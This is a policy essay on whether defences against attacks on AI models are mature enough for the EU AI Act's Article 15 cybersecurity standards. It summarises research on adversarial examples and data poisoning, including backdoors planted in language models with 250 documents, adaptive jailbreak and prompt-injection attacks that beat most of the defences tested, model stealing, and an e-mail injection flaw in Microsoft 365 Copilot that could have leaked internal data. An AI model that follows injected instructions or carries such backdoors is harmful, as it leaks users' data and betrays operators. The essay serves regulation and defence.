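# Are defences against attacks on AI models mature enough for the EU AI Act's cybersecurity standards?

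## What Article 15 requires and what a harmonised standard must contain

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or if it poses a significant risk of harm in certain areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Examples are software that decides on university admissions or rates people's creditworthiness. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must ensure that it meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

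The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards. This works well when engineers agree on how to meet the requirements. Many security researchers say there is no such agreement on how to protect machine-learning models from attacks, because the known defences keep failing. Until engineers agree, it is hard to say what a standard can usefully require.

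### The attacks that Article 15(5) names

The official text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, the text lists five things for which providers need measures "where appropriate".

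| Term in Article 15(5) | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker tampers with the training data | Someone labels photos of strangers wearing a certain badge as "staff", and a door camera trained on them learns to admit anyone with the badge |
| Model poisoning | An attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the provider builds on | A doctored image-recognition network sits in a public repository, and a medical supplier builds a scan reader on top of it |
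| Adversarial example, or model evasion | An attacker alters an input so that the trained model makes a mistake | Pixel changes too small for a radiologist to see turn "tumour" into "healthy" |
| Confidentiality attack | An attacker extracts information about the training data or the model | A competitor sends a credit-scoring service thousands of invented applicants and trains a copy on the answers |
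| Model flaw | No settled meaning | On the narrowest reading, a coding error that makes a CV-screening model favour any file above a certain length |

The credit-scoring example describes model extraction, which is one kind of confidentiality attack. Others target the training data, for instance to find out whether it included a particular patient's record.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the article's terms to the machine-learning literature and find established counterparts for all of them except "model flaws". In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a bug, meaning a coding mistake. The other attacks on the article's list exploit normal properties of a model that works as designed, so it is unclear whether "model flaws" obliges providers to fix bugs or to do something broader. Nolte and colleagues would read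 the term as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, and they want the standards to clarify its meaning.

They also propose a test for what "AI-specific" means. A vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the model was replaced with rules that a human expert wrote by hand. The badge trick in the table would no longer work after that change, but a stolen administrator password would. The list in the article is open-ended, so attacks it omits can still count. For example, Nolte and colleagues would place jailbreaks, which get a language model to ignore its safety constraints, under cybersecurity.

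Providers need measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. Prevention is only one of the five, so a provider that cannot reliably stop adversarial examples may still need some way to detect them and limit the damage.

### Robustness in the Act and in research

Article 15(5) of the Act covers deliberate manipulation of AI systems, and the Act calls protection against it cybersecurity. Researchers who study adversarial examples use a different term, adversarial robustness, for how well a model withstands such manipulation. Readers who know that literature will probably look in Article 15(4), the robustness paragraph, by mistake. Article 15(4) concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within a system or its surroundings. For example, a diagnostic model has a robustness problem in the Act's sense if it gets worse because a hospital's new X-ray machine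 produces slightly different images from the old ones used to train the model.

The split arose during drafting. According to Nolte and colleagues, the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the AI Act builds put resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act. Recital 27 of the final text still places it under technical robustness. The split is also hard to square with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyber threat includes accidents as well as attacks.

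Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults, while Article 15(5) requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read the second requirement as a slightly lower standard, because a provider has more control over its own errors than over what outsiders do. Article 15(4) also calls for both technical and organisational measures, whereas Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. It is therefore unclear how far a provider can rely on organisational measures against attacks, such as a guard who watches people use a face scanner.

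Machine-learning papers mostly test models, while the Act regulates whole systems, including their sensors, databases, interfaces and filters. Nolte and colleagues conclude that each component needs its own assessment and that the results must be combined to judge the whole system. If so, a successful laboratory attack on a model is evidence about the system's compliance but does not decide it.

### How much protection is "appropriate"

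Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure. Articles 8 and 9 offer a little guidance. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues read this allowance as an admission that complex models cannot resist every attack. Nobody can foresee every attack, and no defence guarantees complete protection even against a known one, because attackers adapt to the defence.

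This reading seems right, and it keeps the article from demanding the impossible, but it does not tell a provider when it has done enough. Two competent teams could examine the same medical scanner and disagree about whether evasion attacks call for any special measure, and "where appropriate" would not settle the disagreement. Nolte and colleagues do infer from the phrase that the provider must at least consider the training data, the pre-trained components, the inputs and the model individually. They look to standards and Commission guidelines for much of the rest.

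### How a standard acquires legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

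That citation creates the presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI standards, this in practice shifts the burden of proof to the public authority, which must disprove conformity. A standard has no such effect before it is cited. In February 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

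The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z, which maps its clauses to the law and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. If JTC 21 left adversarial examples out of its cybersecurity standard, providers would still have to meet the duty in Article 15(5), but they would have to work out how on their own. If the committee instead included a defence that does not work, systems using it would be presumed to comply even though an attacker could fool them. The European Parliament or a member state could object, and the Commission could restrict or withdraw the standard's citation, but the systems might already be in use by then.

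### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), document C(2025) 3871, contains the drafters' instructions. It replaced a 2023 request that predated the final Act. It lists ten areas for standards and, like the Act, separates robustness (Article 15(4)) from cybersecurity (Article 15(5)). Defences against the attacks in the table therefore belong in the cybersecurity standard, currently in draft as prEN 18282. The request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after its adoption. The committee missed it, and that October CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work.

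The European Commission wants specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance. "Where applicable", standards must include "objectively verifiable criteria" and procedures for verification, validation and testing. The cybersecurity specifications must also "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(5). Taken literally, that requirement covers every attack the paragraph names.

Under the same annex, the drafters must take account of the state of the art, which it defines as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience and accepted as good practice. The state of the art "does not necessarily imply" the latest research that is still experimental or has "insufficient technological maturity". The drafters must cover adversarial examples and poisoning, but they may leave out techniques that are not mature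 enough. These two instructions conflict if no technique against a named attack is mature enough.

The wording "does not necessarily imply" allows the drafters to omit immature techniques but does not require them to. The definition also applies to "products, processes and services", so a method of assessing attacks could be state of the art at a time when no defence is.

The Commission's review of the finished text further limits what a harmonised standard can contain. Reviewers will use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC and summarised for the Ombudsman. Under the checklist, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company, its competence or its resources. When the Commission tried the checklist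 on all the drafts in February 2025, the level of detail of the technical requirements was among the main problems it found.

### Process, test and threshold requirements

A standard can ask for quite different things, and they do not all need the same maturity. Take a face-verification system, which compares a live camera image with a passport photograph and decides whether they show the same person. (The Act leaves systems that do only this out of its high-risk biometric category, so the example is purely illustrative.)

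A process requirement makes the provider take certain steps. The provider might have to write a threat model, which states who would want to pass as another traveller, what they know about the system and what they can do to their own appearance, and then record the measures it chose in response. A test requirement makes the provider run a specified test and report the result. For instance, volunteers might try to pass as someone else while wearing spectacle frames printed with a pattern computed against the provider's model, and the provider would report how often the system accepts them. A threshold requirement sets the result the system must achieve, such as rejecting at least 99 of every 100 such attempts.

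To require the threat model, engineers need only agree on which questions to ask. To require the test, they also need an attack procedure that gives the same result in different laboratories and stays informative after a provider has built a defence with that test in mind. To set the threshold, they need all of this plus a known way for an ordinary provider to reach the figure and some reason to think that 99 protects travellers where 95 would not.

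If a standard obliges every provider to install a particular defence, that defence must demonstrably work, because the drafters would be vouching for it. Such a clause is easy to misclassify because it prescribes a step, which on paper makes it a process requirement.

The Commission's documents do not settle which kind JTC 21 should write. A recital of the standardisation request calls harmonised standards "performance-based", which suggests thresholds, while the annex accepts "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications. The reviewers' checklist is strictest about process requirements. A clause about training a provider's security staff would probably fail it, but a clause requiring the provider to document which attacks it considered for this particular system, and what it changed as a result, is more likely to pass because the document concerns the product.

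The case against codifying the defences can now be put in three steps:

1. A standard should codify only consolidated technique.
2. The defences against the attacks in Article 15(5) are not consolidated.
3. So a standard should not codify them.

The Commission's definition of the state of the art supports the first step, though more as sensible policy than as a legal requirement. The second step is an empirical claim that may hold for some attacks and not for others. Even if both are true, the conclusion applies only to thresholds and to clauses that prescribe a particular defence. A requirement to write a threat model doesn't codify any defence, and a requirement to run a test codifies a method of measurement, whose maturity is a separate question.

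### When the duty applies

Article 15 does not yet bind providers. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in standards and national authorities, among other reasons. The amendment does not change the text of Article 15, but it adds to the Act a route to compliance that already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system within the scope of that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets that law's conditions, which include a declaration of conformity covering those requirements.

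The new starting date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

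## Whether defences against evasion, poisoning and extraction hold up

The claim that defences against the attacks in Article 15(5) are not consolidated is true of some attacks and only partly true of others. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, surveys the known attacks and defences.

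The taxonomy separates predictive systems, which output a label or a score, from generative systems, which output text or images. It sorts attacks in each group by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, such as being able to change the training data or only send queries. The main classes for predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, with model extraction counted as a privacy attack. These classes nearly match the list in Article 15(5). Generative systems also face attacks through the prompt, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model will read.

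Vassilev and colleagues report that most defences are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, and no proof rules out a better attack. Researchers also test them under different assumptions, which makes the results hard to compare. The survey describes countermeasures for each class of attack but does not require any of them. It also recommends no acceptable level of risk, because that depends too much on the application. NIST offers the survey as voluntary groundwork for later standards. JTC 21 could use its vocabulary and list of attacks in a clause on threat models, but the survey gives no threshold for judging whether a defence is adequate.

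### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Evasion has the clearest measurements, usually of robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has made the most damaging change the threat model allows. In the most common set-up, the attacker may shift each colour value in an image by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people barely notice. Testers cannot try every permitted change, so they run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and it drops if someone later finds a better attack.

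The main defence is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues developed into its modern form in 2018. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error on the training data small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case error small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the error. The inner maximisation finds the change δ that most increases the current model's error without moving any colour value by more than ε. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers run an approximate attack on every batch of images, which takes a lot of computation. The model learns to resist only the kind of change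 the inner problem allows, so training against faint changes to the whole image does not prepare a door camera for a printed badge.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the results. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. An ordinary model gets 94.78% of the unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones. The 2018 model by Madry and colleagues gets 44.04% of the attacked images right. The leader gets 73.71%, after training on 300 million extra synthetic images. On a similar test with 100 classes, the leader gets only 42.66%. The newest models in the CIFAR-10 ranking date from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting.

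In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured the accuracy lost to this robustness. The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary model and 99.50% for the best undefended model. The leader therefore makes about twelve times as many mistakes as the best undefended model when nobody is attacking. Bunzel also compared 184 adversarially trained models with undefended models of the same or a similar design, and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. Article 15 requires accuracy as well as cybersecurity, and for a medical scanner the two duties could conflict.

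### What certified robustness guarantees

Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each and returns the class that wins most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p. Then no change to the input smaller than R can alter the answer, where

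$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is the two-class version of the bound, which lumps all other classes together as one rival with probability 1 − p. The reasoning is short. Moving the input by a distance R moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the winner's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), and it reaches one half exactly when R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

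If σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and colour values range from 0 to 1, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. This distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly can change each value by about 0.0017, or 0.4 of a step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

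The guarantee also covers little when an attacker concentrates the change in a few colour values. It covers a change of 0.5 to one value, but not to two. A sticker of 50 × 50 pixels that changes every value beneath it by 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 43, nearly 70 times the radius. The classifier might still label that image correctly, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Certifying against the sticker at the same p would take noise with a standard deviation of about 34, which would make the picture unrecognisable.

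Other methods prove properties of the network directly. One model in the CIFAR-10 ranking has been proven to resist the 8-level attack on at least 32.24% of the images. It still classifies 32.64% correctly under the best attack tried, so the true figure lies between the two, an unusually narrow range. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Defences that adaptive attacks broke

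Vassilev and colleagues name only three families of evasion defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification takes too much computation for large networks. Many other defences failed as soon as somebody attacked them properly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated several defences that hid the gradient, the signal that tells an attacker which way to change an input. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences and urged researchers to design an attack for each new defence, known as an adaptive attack, instead of rerunning the well-known ones. Three published defences in the CIFAR-10 ranking now score below 0.3%.

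Weak testing can still make a defence look stronger than it is. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The second-placed entry adds a filtering step called MeanSparse to the leading model and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An adaptive attack lowers its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same model without MeanSparse. Bunzel, who used the AutoAttack figures, still lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust model.

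Language models make defences harder to build and evaluate. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on securing them is not making progress. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label. For chatbots, researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer, and attackers can type anything, so there is no ε to bound the inner problem of adversarial training and no radius to certify. Evaluation is also less reliable, because researchers often use another language model to judge the answers and can't repeat experiments when companies update their models without notice. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see barely any improvement in the worst case.

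In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks, but over 95% of adaptive ones. The attack success rate against a model trained to ignore injected instructions likewise rose from 2% to 96%. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

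These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some tests they could see a filter's confidence score, which a real service could hide. Nasr and colleagues also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. The result mainly undermines the way people test defences. Most of these defences would have passed a standard that required providers to run a fixed list of attack prompts. That weakness would matter for high-risk systems such as CV-screening software built on a language model, since applicants write the text that the model reads.

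Some newer defences check a model's actions from outside without changing the model. For example, they might block an e-mail to an unapproved address regardless of what the model has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing such checks against an attacker who knows the rules, using 97 tasks and 629 security cases. According to the paper, nobody yet knew whether the checks would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

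### Poisoning

An attacker may need very few documents to poison a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, which in this case made the model produce gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

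A standard that limited contamination by percentage would therefore protect large models poorly. For example, if it allowed at most 0.001% of the training text to come from unverified sources, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data could still include about 1,500 unverified documents of the length used in the study, six times as many as the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though further training on clean text weakened the backdoor in one of their experiments. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that, in models that act as agents, backdoors planted in the pretraining text survived three later stages of training on clean data. The paper recommends controlling what enters the training data, but considers monitoring the deployed system's actions more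 practical because nobody can guarantee clean data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can also survive defences applied to the data.

Ordinary accuracy tests usually detect poisoning that ruins a whole predictive model, but they miss poisoning that targets a few inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues call "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Most tools for finding backdoors are designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, and they do worse with subtler triggers.

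Certified defences also exist against poisoning. A developer can split the training data into, for example, 100 parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. If each poisoned record can affect only one part, a vote of 70 to 30 is safe from any 19 poisoned records, because the attacker must flip 20 votes to force a tie. One drawback is that each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. Another is that 19 records is a small number for an attacker who can write to a public website.

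Pre-trained components are the hardest case. A company that downloads an image-recognition network cannot inspect its weights for a hidden exploit the way it could often audit open-source code. Vassilev and colleagues describe robustness to this kind of supply-chain poisoning as a critical open problem. They suggest access controls, records of where data came from and cryptographic checks that nobody has altered a file. These are established security practices and suit a process requirement. However, a signature can only confirm that a file came from a particular hospital, and a dishonest employee there could have tampered with it before it was signed.

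### Extraction and leaks of training data

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, using only ordinary customer access. They estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. The rest of each model stayed secret. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists a few other isolated components that researchers had extracted, including prompts and the method a model uses to choose its next word.

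However, a competitor may not need the original parameters. The invented credit applicants in the earlier example are used to copy a model's behaviour, and even an imperfect copy can be valuable. Vassilev and colleagues report that recovering an exact model is impossible in general, and that recovering even a functionally equivalent one is computationally infeasible in the worst case. Against more practical attacks, providers can limit the number of queries or flag suspicious ones, but a determined attacker with money can get around both, so these defences mostly make copying more expensive. A standard could ask providers to report how expensive, for instance by stating how many queries a specified procedure needs to copy the model to a given accuracy, although a procedure that needs fewer queries might appear later.

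Training data has a much firmer defence, differential privacy. A developer adds enough noise during training that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This limits how well an attacker can tell whether a particular patient's record was in the data, but it does not stop anyone from copying the model.

There is no agreed way to choose ε, although the mathematics is settled. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which on this definition allows a factor of more than 300 million. Real leakage is usually far smaller than the worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend auditing as well. In an audit, the developer plants artificial records in the training data and measures how much the finished model reveals about them. A standard could reasonably require this test.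 It could also easily set a maximum ε, but the chosen value would be hard to justify.

### What a test or a threshold could rest on

People who work on these defences can fairly reply that even a narrow guarantee is useful, because a certificate from randomised smoothing holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the change stays inside the radius. Public attack suites have also made it harder to pass off a weak defence as a strong one. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack produced stricter results than almost all of the original evaluations. Rando and colleagues are pessimistic, but they recommend work on small, formally defined problems because researchers can measure progress on them.

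This is a good argument for a test requirement, at least for image classifiers. AutoAttack is public and needs no tuning, so different laboratories should get nearly the same figure. But developers can tailor defences to it, so RobustBench also flags doubtful scores and invites adaptive attacks. A standard could do the same, requiring AutoAttack as a minimum and then an attack by an independent tester who knows how the defence works.

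The Commission's reviewers want reproducible tests, but the result of the independent attempt would depend on the tester's skill. A successful attack is still easy to reproduce, because anyone can run the tester's altered images through the model. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, since a more skilled tester might have succeeded. For language models, most of the test would consist of attempts by people, who still find attacks that automated methods miss.

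The argument for thresholds is much weaker, even leaving aside how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. Only five models in the CIFAR-10 ranking reach 70% robust accuracy, and they only have to sort thumbnails into ten classes. A new attack could push any of them below 70% after a system using it had gone on sale. The limit of 8 brightness levels is a research convention with no particular connection to what an attacker would do to a door camera. A threshold for certified accuracy would at least be safe from new attacks, and an auditor could check it, but a camera could meet it and still admit everyone who wears the printed badge.

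## Which attacks occur in practice, and the case for baseline security requirements

Many practitioners who defend AI systems think that researchers study the wrong attackers. If the practitioners are right, a standard should not adopt the researchers' threat models, even if there were a perfect defence against those attackers.

### What attackers do to deployed systems

The best-known case for this view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by academics and by practitioners from companies including Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

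They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot fake web pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages from the 40 most commonly targeted domains. Two of the authors reviewed about half of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. These pages used simple tricks. For example, 25 altered the imitated company's name in the logo, 23 blurred the logo and 16 left the name out.

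Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that anyone used a gradient to make these pages, but they cannot rule it out, because a computed change can look the same as a lucky guess. In their 2023 slides, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Newer papers often rely on the same evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks.

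Real attackers also know less than the attackers in most papers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the four layers of Facebook's spam defences. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and the deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are mainly used there. A blocked spammer cannot tell which layer blocked the post, and the first layer stops anyone who sends thousands of test posts in a short time.

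Papers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winners needed only 320 queries, but they were two professionals who finished on the last day of the 42-day contest. Someone working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to include the attacker's time and expertise, and the defender's costs.

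The evidence comes from spam and phishing, where attackers want to reach as many people as possible and simple tricks work well enough. Spam and phishing filters are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Someone who wants to fool a particular face scanner or credit-scoring model has different incentives and might put in more effort.

### What companies worry about and what they expose

Surveys cover a wider range of systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of them large. Of the 25 that gave usable answers, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations named poisoning, six named model stealing and only two named adversarial examples. None named physical adversarial examples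 such as the printed badge, but few of the organisations made products like cars or drones.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning worried people because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon posted racist tweets. People corrupted Tay only by sending it messages.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs, as the strongest evasion attacks require. A larger share, 34.6%, reported that outsiders had enough access for attacks that do not require inspecting the model.

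The number of queries matters too. Of the 11 such attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

Poisoning research is similarly mismatched with practice. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, whereas 71.6% of the practitioners said that outsiders could not access their training data. However, some of those practitioners take much of their data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it first, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. Of all the practitioners, 48.1% also fine-tune models that someone else trained, which an attacker could poison before they download them.

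Grosse and colleagues conclude that each of the six kinds of attack they studied is possible against some systems, but that few systems are open to all six. They therefore call the words "where appropriate" in Article 15 crucial. Their finding supports requiring a threat model for each system and counts against setting a single robustness threshold for all systems. They also take it as a reason for regulation that practitioners who knew more about security did not restrict access any more than others did.

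The newest survey, reported in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller, with 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in cybersecurity tended to be more concerned about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This is weak evidence given the sample size, but it suggests that surveys of machine-learning developers may understate the concern among security staff.

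### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the practitioners' view into a calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and making it robust lowers its accuracy by z. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as normal ones. If every mistake costs the same, the robust model pays for itself only if

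$$z < pA$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, making it robust can prevent an accuracy loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy by more than that. Bunzel measured average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points, which robustness could offset only if attacks made up between 4% and 18% of all inputs. This comparison leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to over 1,000 times higher for a robust model. They recommend that most companies change the system around the model instead of using a robust one.

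The answer changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If it costs r times as much, their equation gives

$$z < \frac{r\,p\,A}{1 - p + r\,p}$$

At r = 100, with the smaller of Bunzel's losses, robustness has a net benefit once about one input in 2,600 is an attack. With the larger loss, the threshold is about one in 440. The case against robust models therefore depends heavily on how common attacks are and how much harm they do, and companies rarely know either.

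The result of the calculation also depends on whose losses it counts. An applicant who fools CV-screening software takes an interview from somebody else, while the employer may lose very little. The AI Act is supposed to protect the other applicant, so the employer's losses alone are not enough to decide what a standard should require.

### Why few reports are weak evidence

A shortage of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare if companies are not looking for them. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on machine-learning systems. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks would be, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

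UK government surveys also suggest that many businesses lack security practices specific to AI. The *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* found that 47% of businesses using AI had no such practices, and another 13% were unsure. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the later *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had them.

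Language models have also made one kind of attack much easier, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in an e-mail or web page that the model reads. The attacker needs neither gradients nor access to the model. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mails and documents. A single e-mail from a stranger could have made the assistant leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Researchers found the flaw, so it is evidence that the attack was practical, but not that criminals were using it.

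The survey by Grosse and colleagues misses much of this change because they collected answers between April and July 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A company that counted only outsiders with direct access to its model would also miss anyone who can send the company an e-mail.

The practitioners are still right that attackers prefer easy methods, and prompt injection is easy. They are also right that a good remedy may be outside the model. An assistant that cannot send data to outside addresses will leak less, even if it follows malicious instructions in an e-mail.

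### The UK code and the ETSI standard

If the remedy often lies outside the model, a standard can require useful safeguards without measuring the model's robustness. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) takes this approach. The code is voluntary and covers AI systems generally, including generative AI. The government submitted it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body separate from CEN and CENELEC, as the basis for a global standard.

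ETSI published the result as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. National standards bodies voted on a revised version, which became the European Standard EN 304 223 that December. The standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), remains very close to the UK code. It has 13 principles, divided into 72 provisions, and no numerical threshold. Forty-nine of the provisions include a requirement ("shall"), and the other 23 only make recommendations ("should").

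The principles follow a system through its life. Take a company that builds CV-screening software on a language model and sells it to employers:

- **Design:** The company trains its staff, assesses the threats and gives the software access only to the data and systems it needs.
- **Development:** It keeps an inventory of its models and data, controls who can change them, records where public training data came from and tests the product.
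- **Deployment:** The employer, as the system's operator, tells users how the software uses their data and how it might fail.
- **Maintenance:** The company supplies security updates, while the employer keeps logs and should check them for signs of an attack.
- **End of life:** Both securely delete data and models they no longer need.

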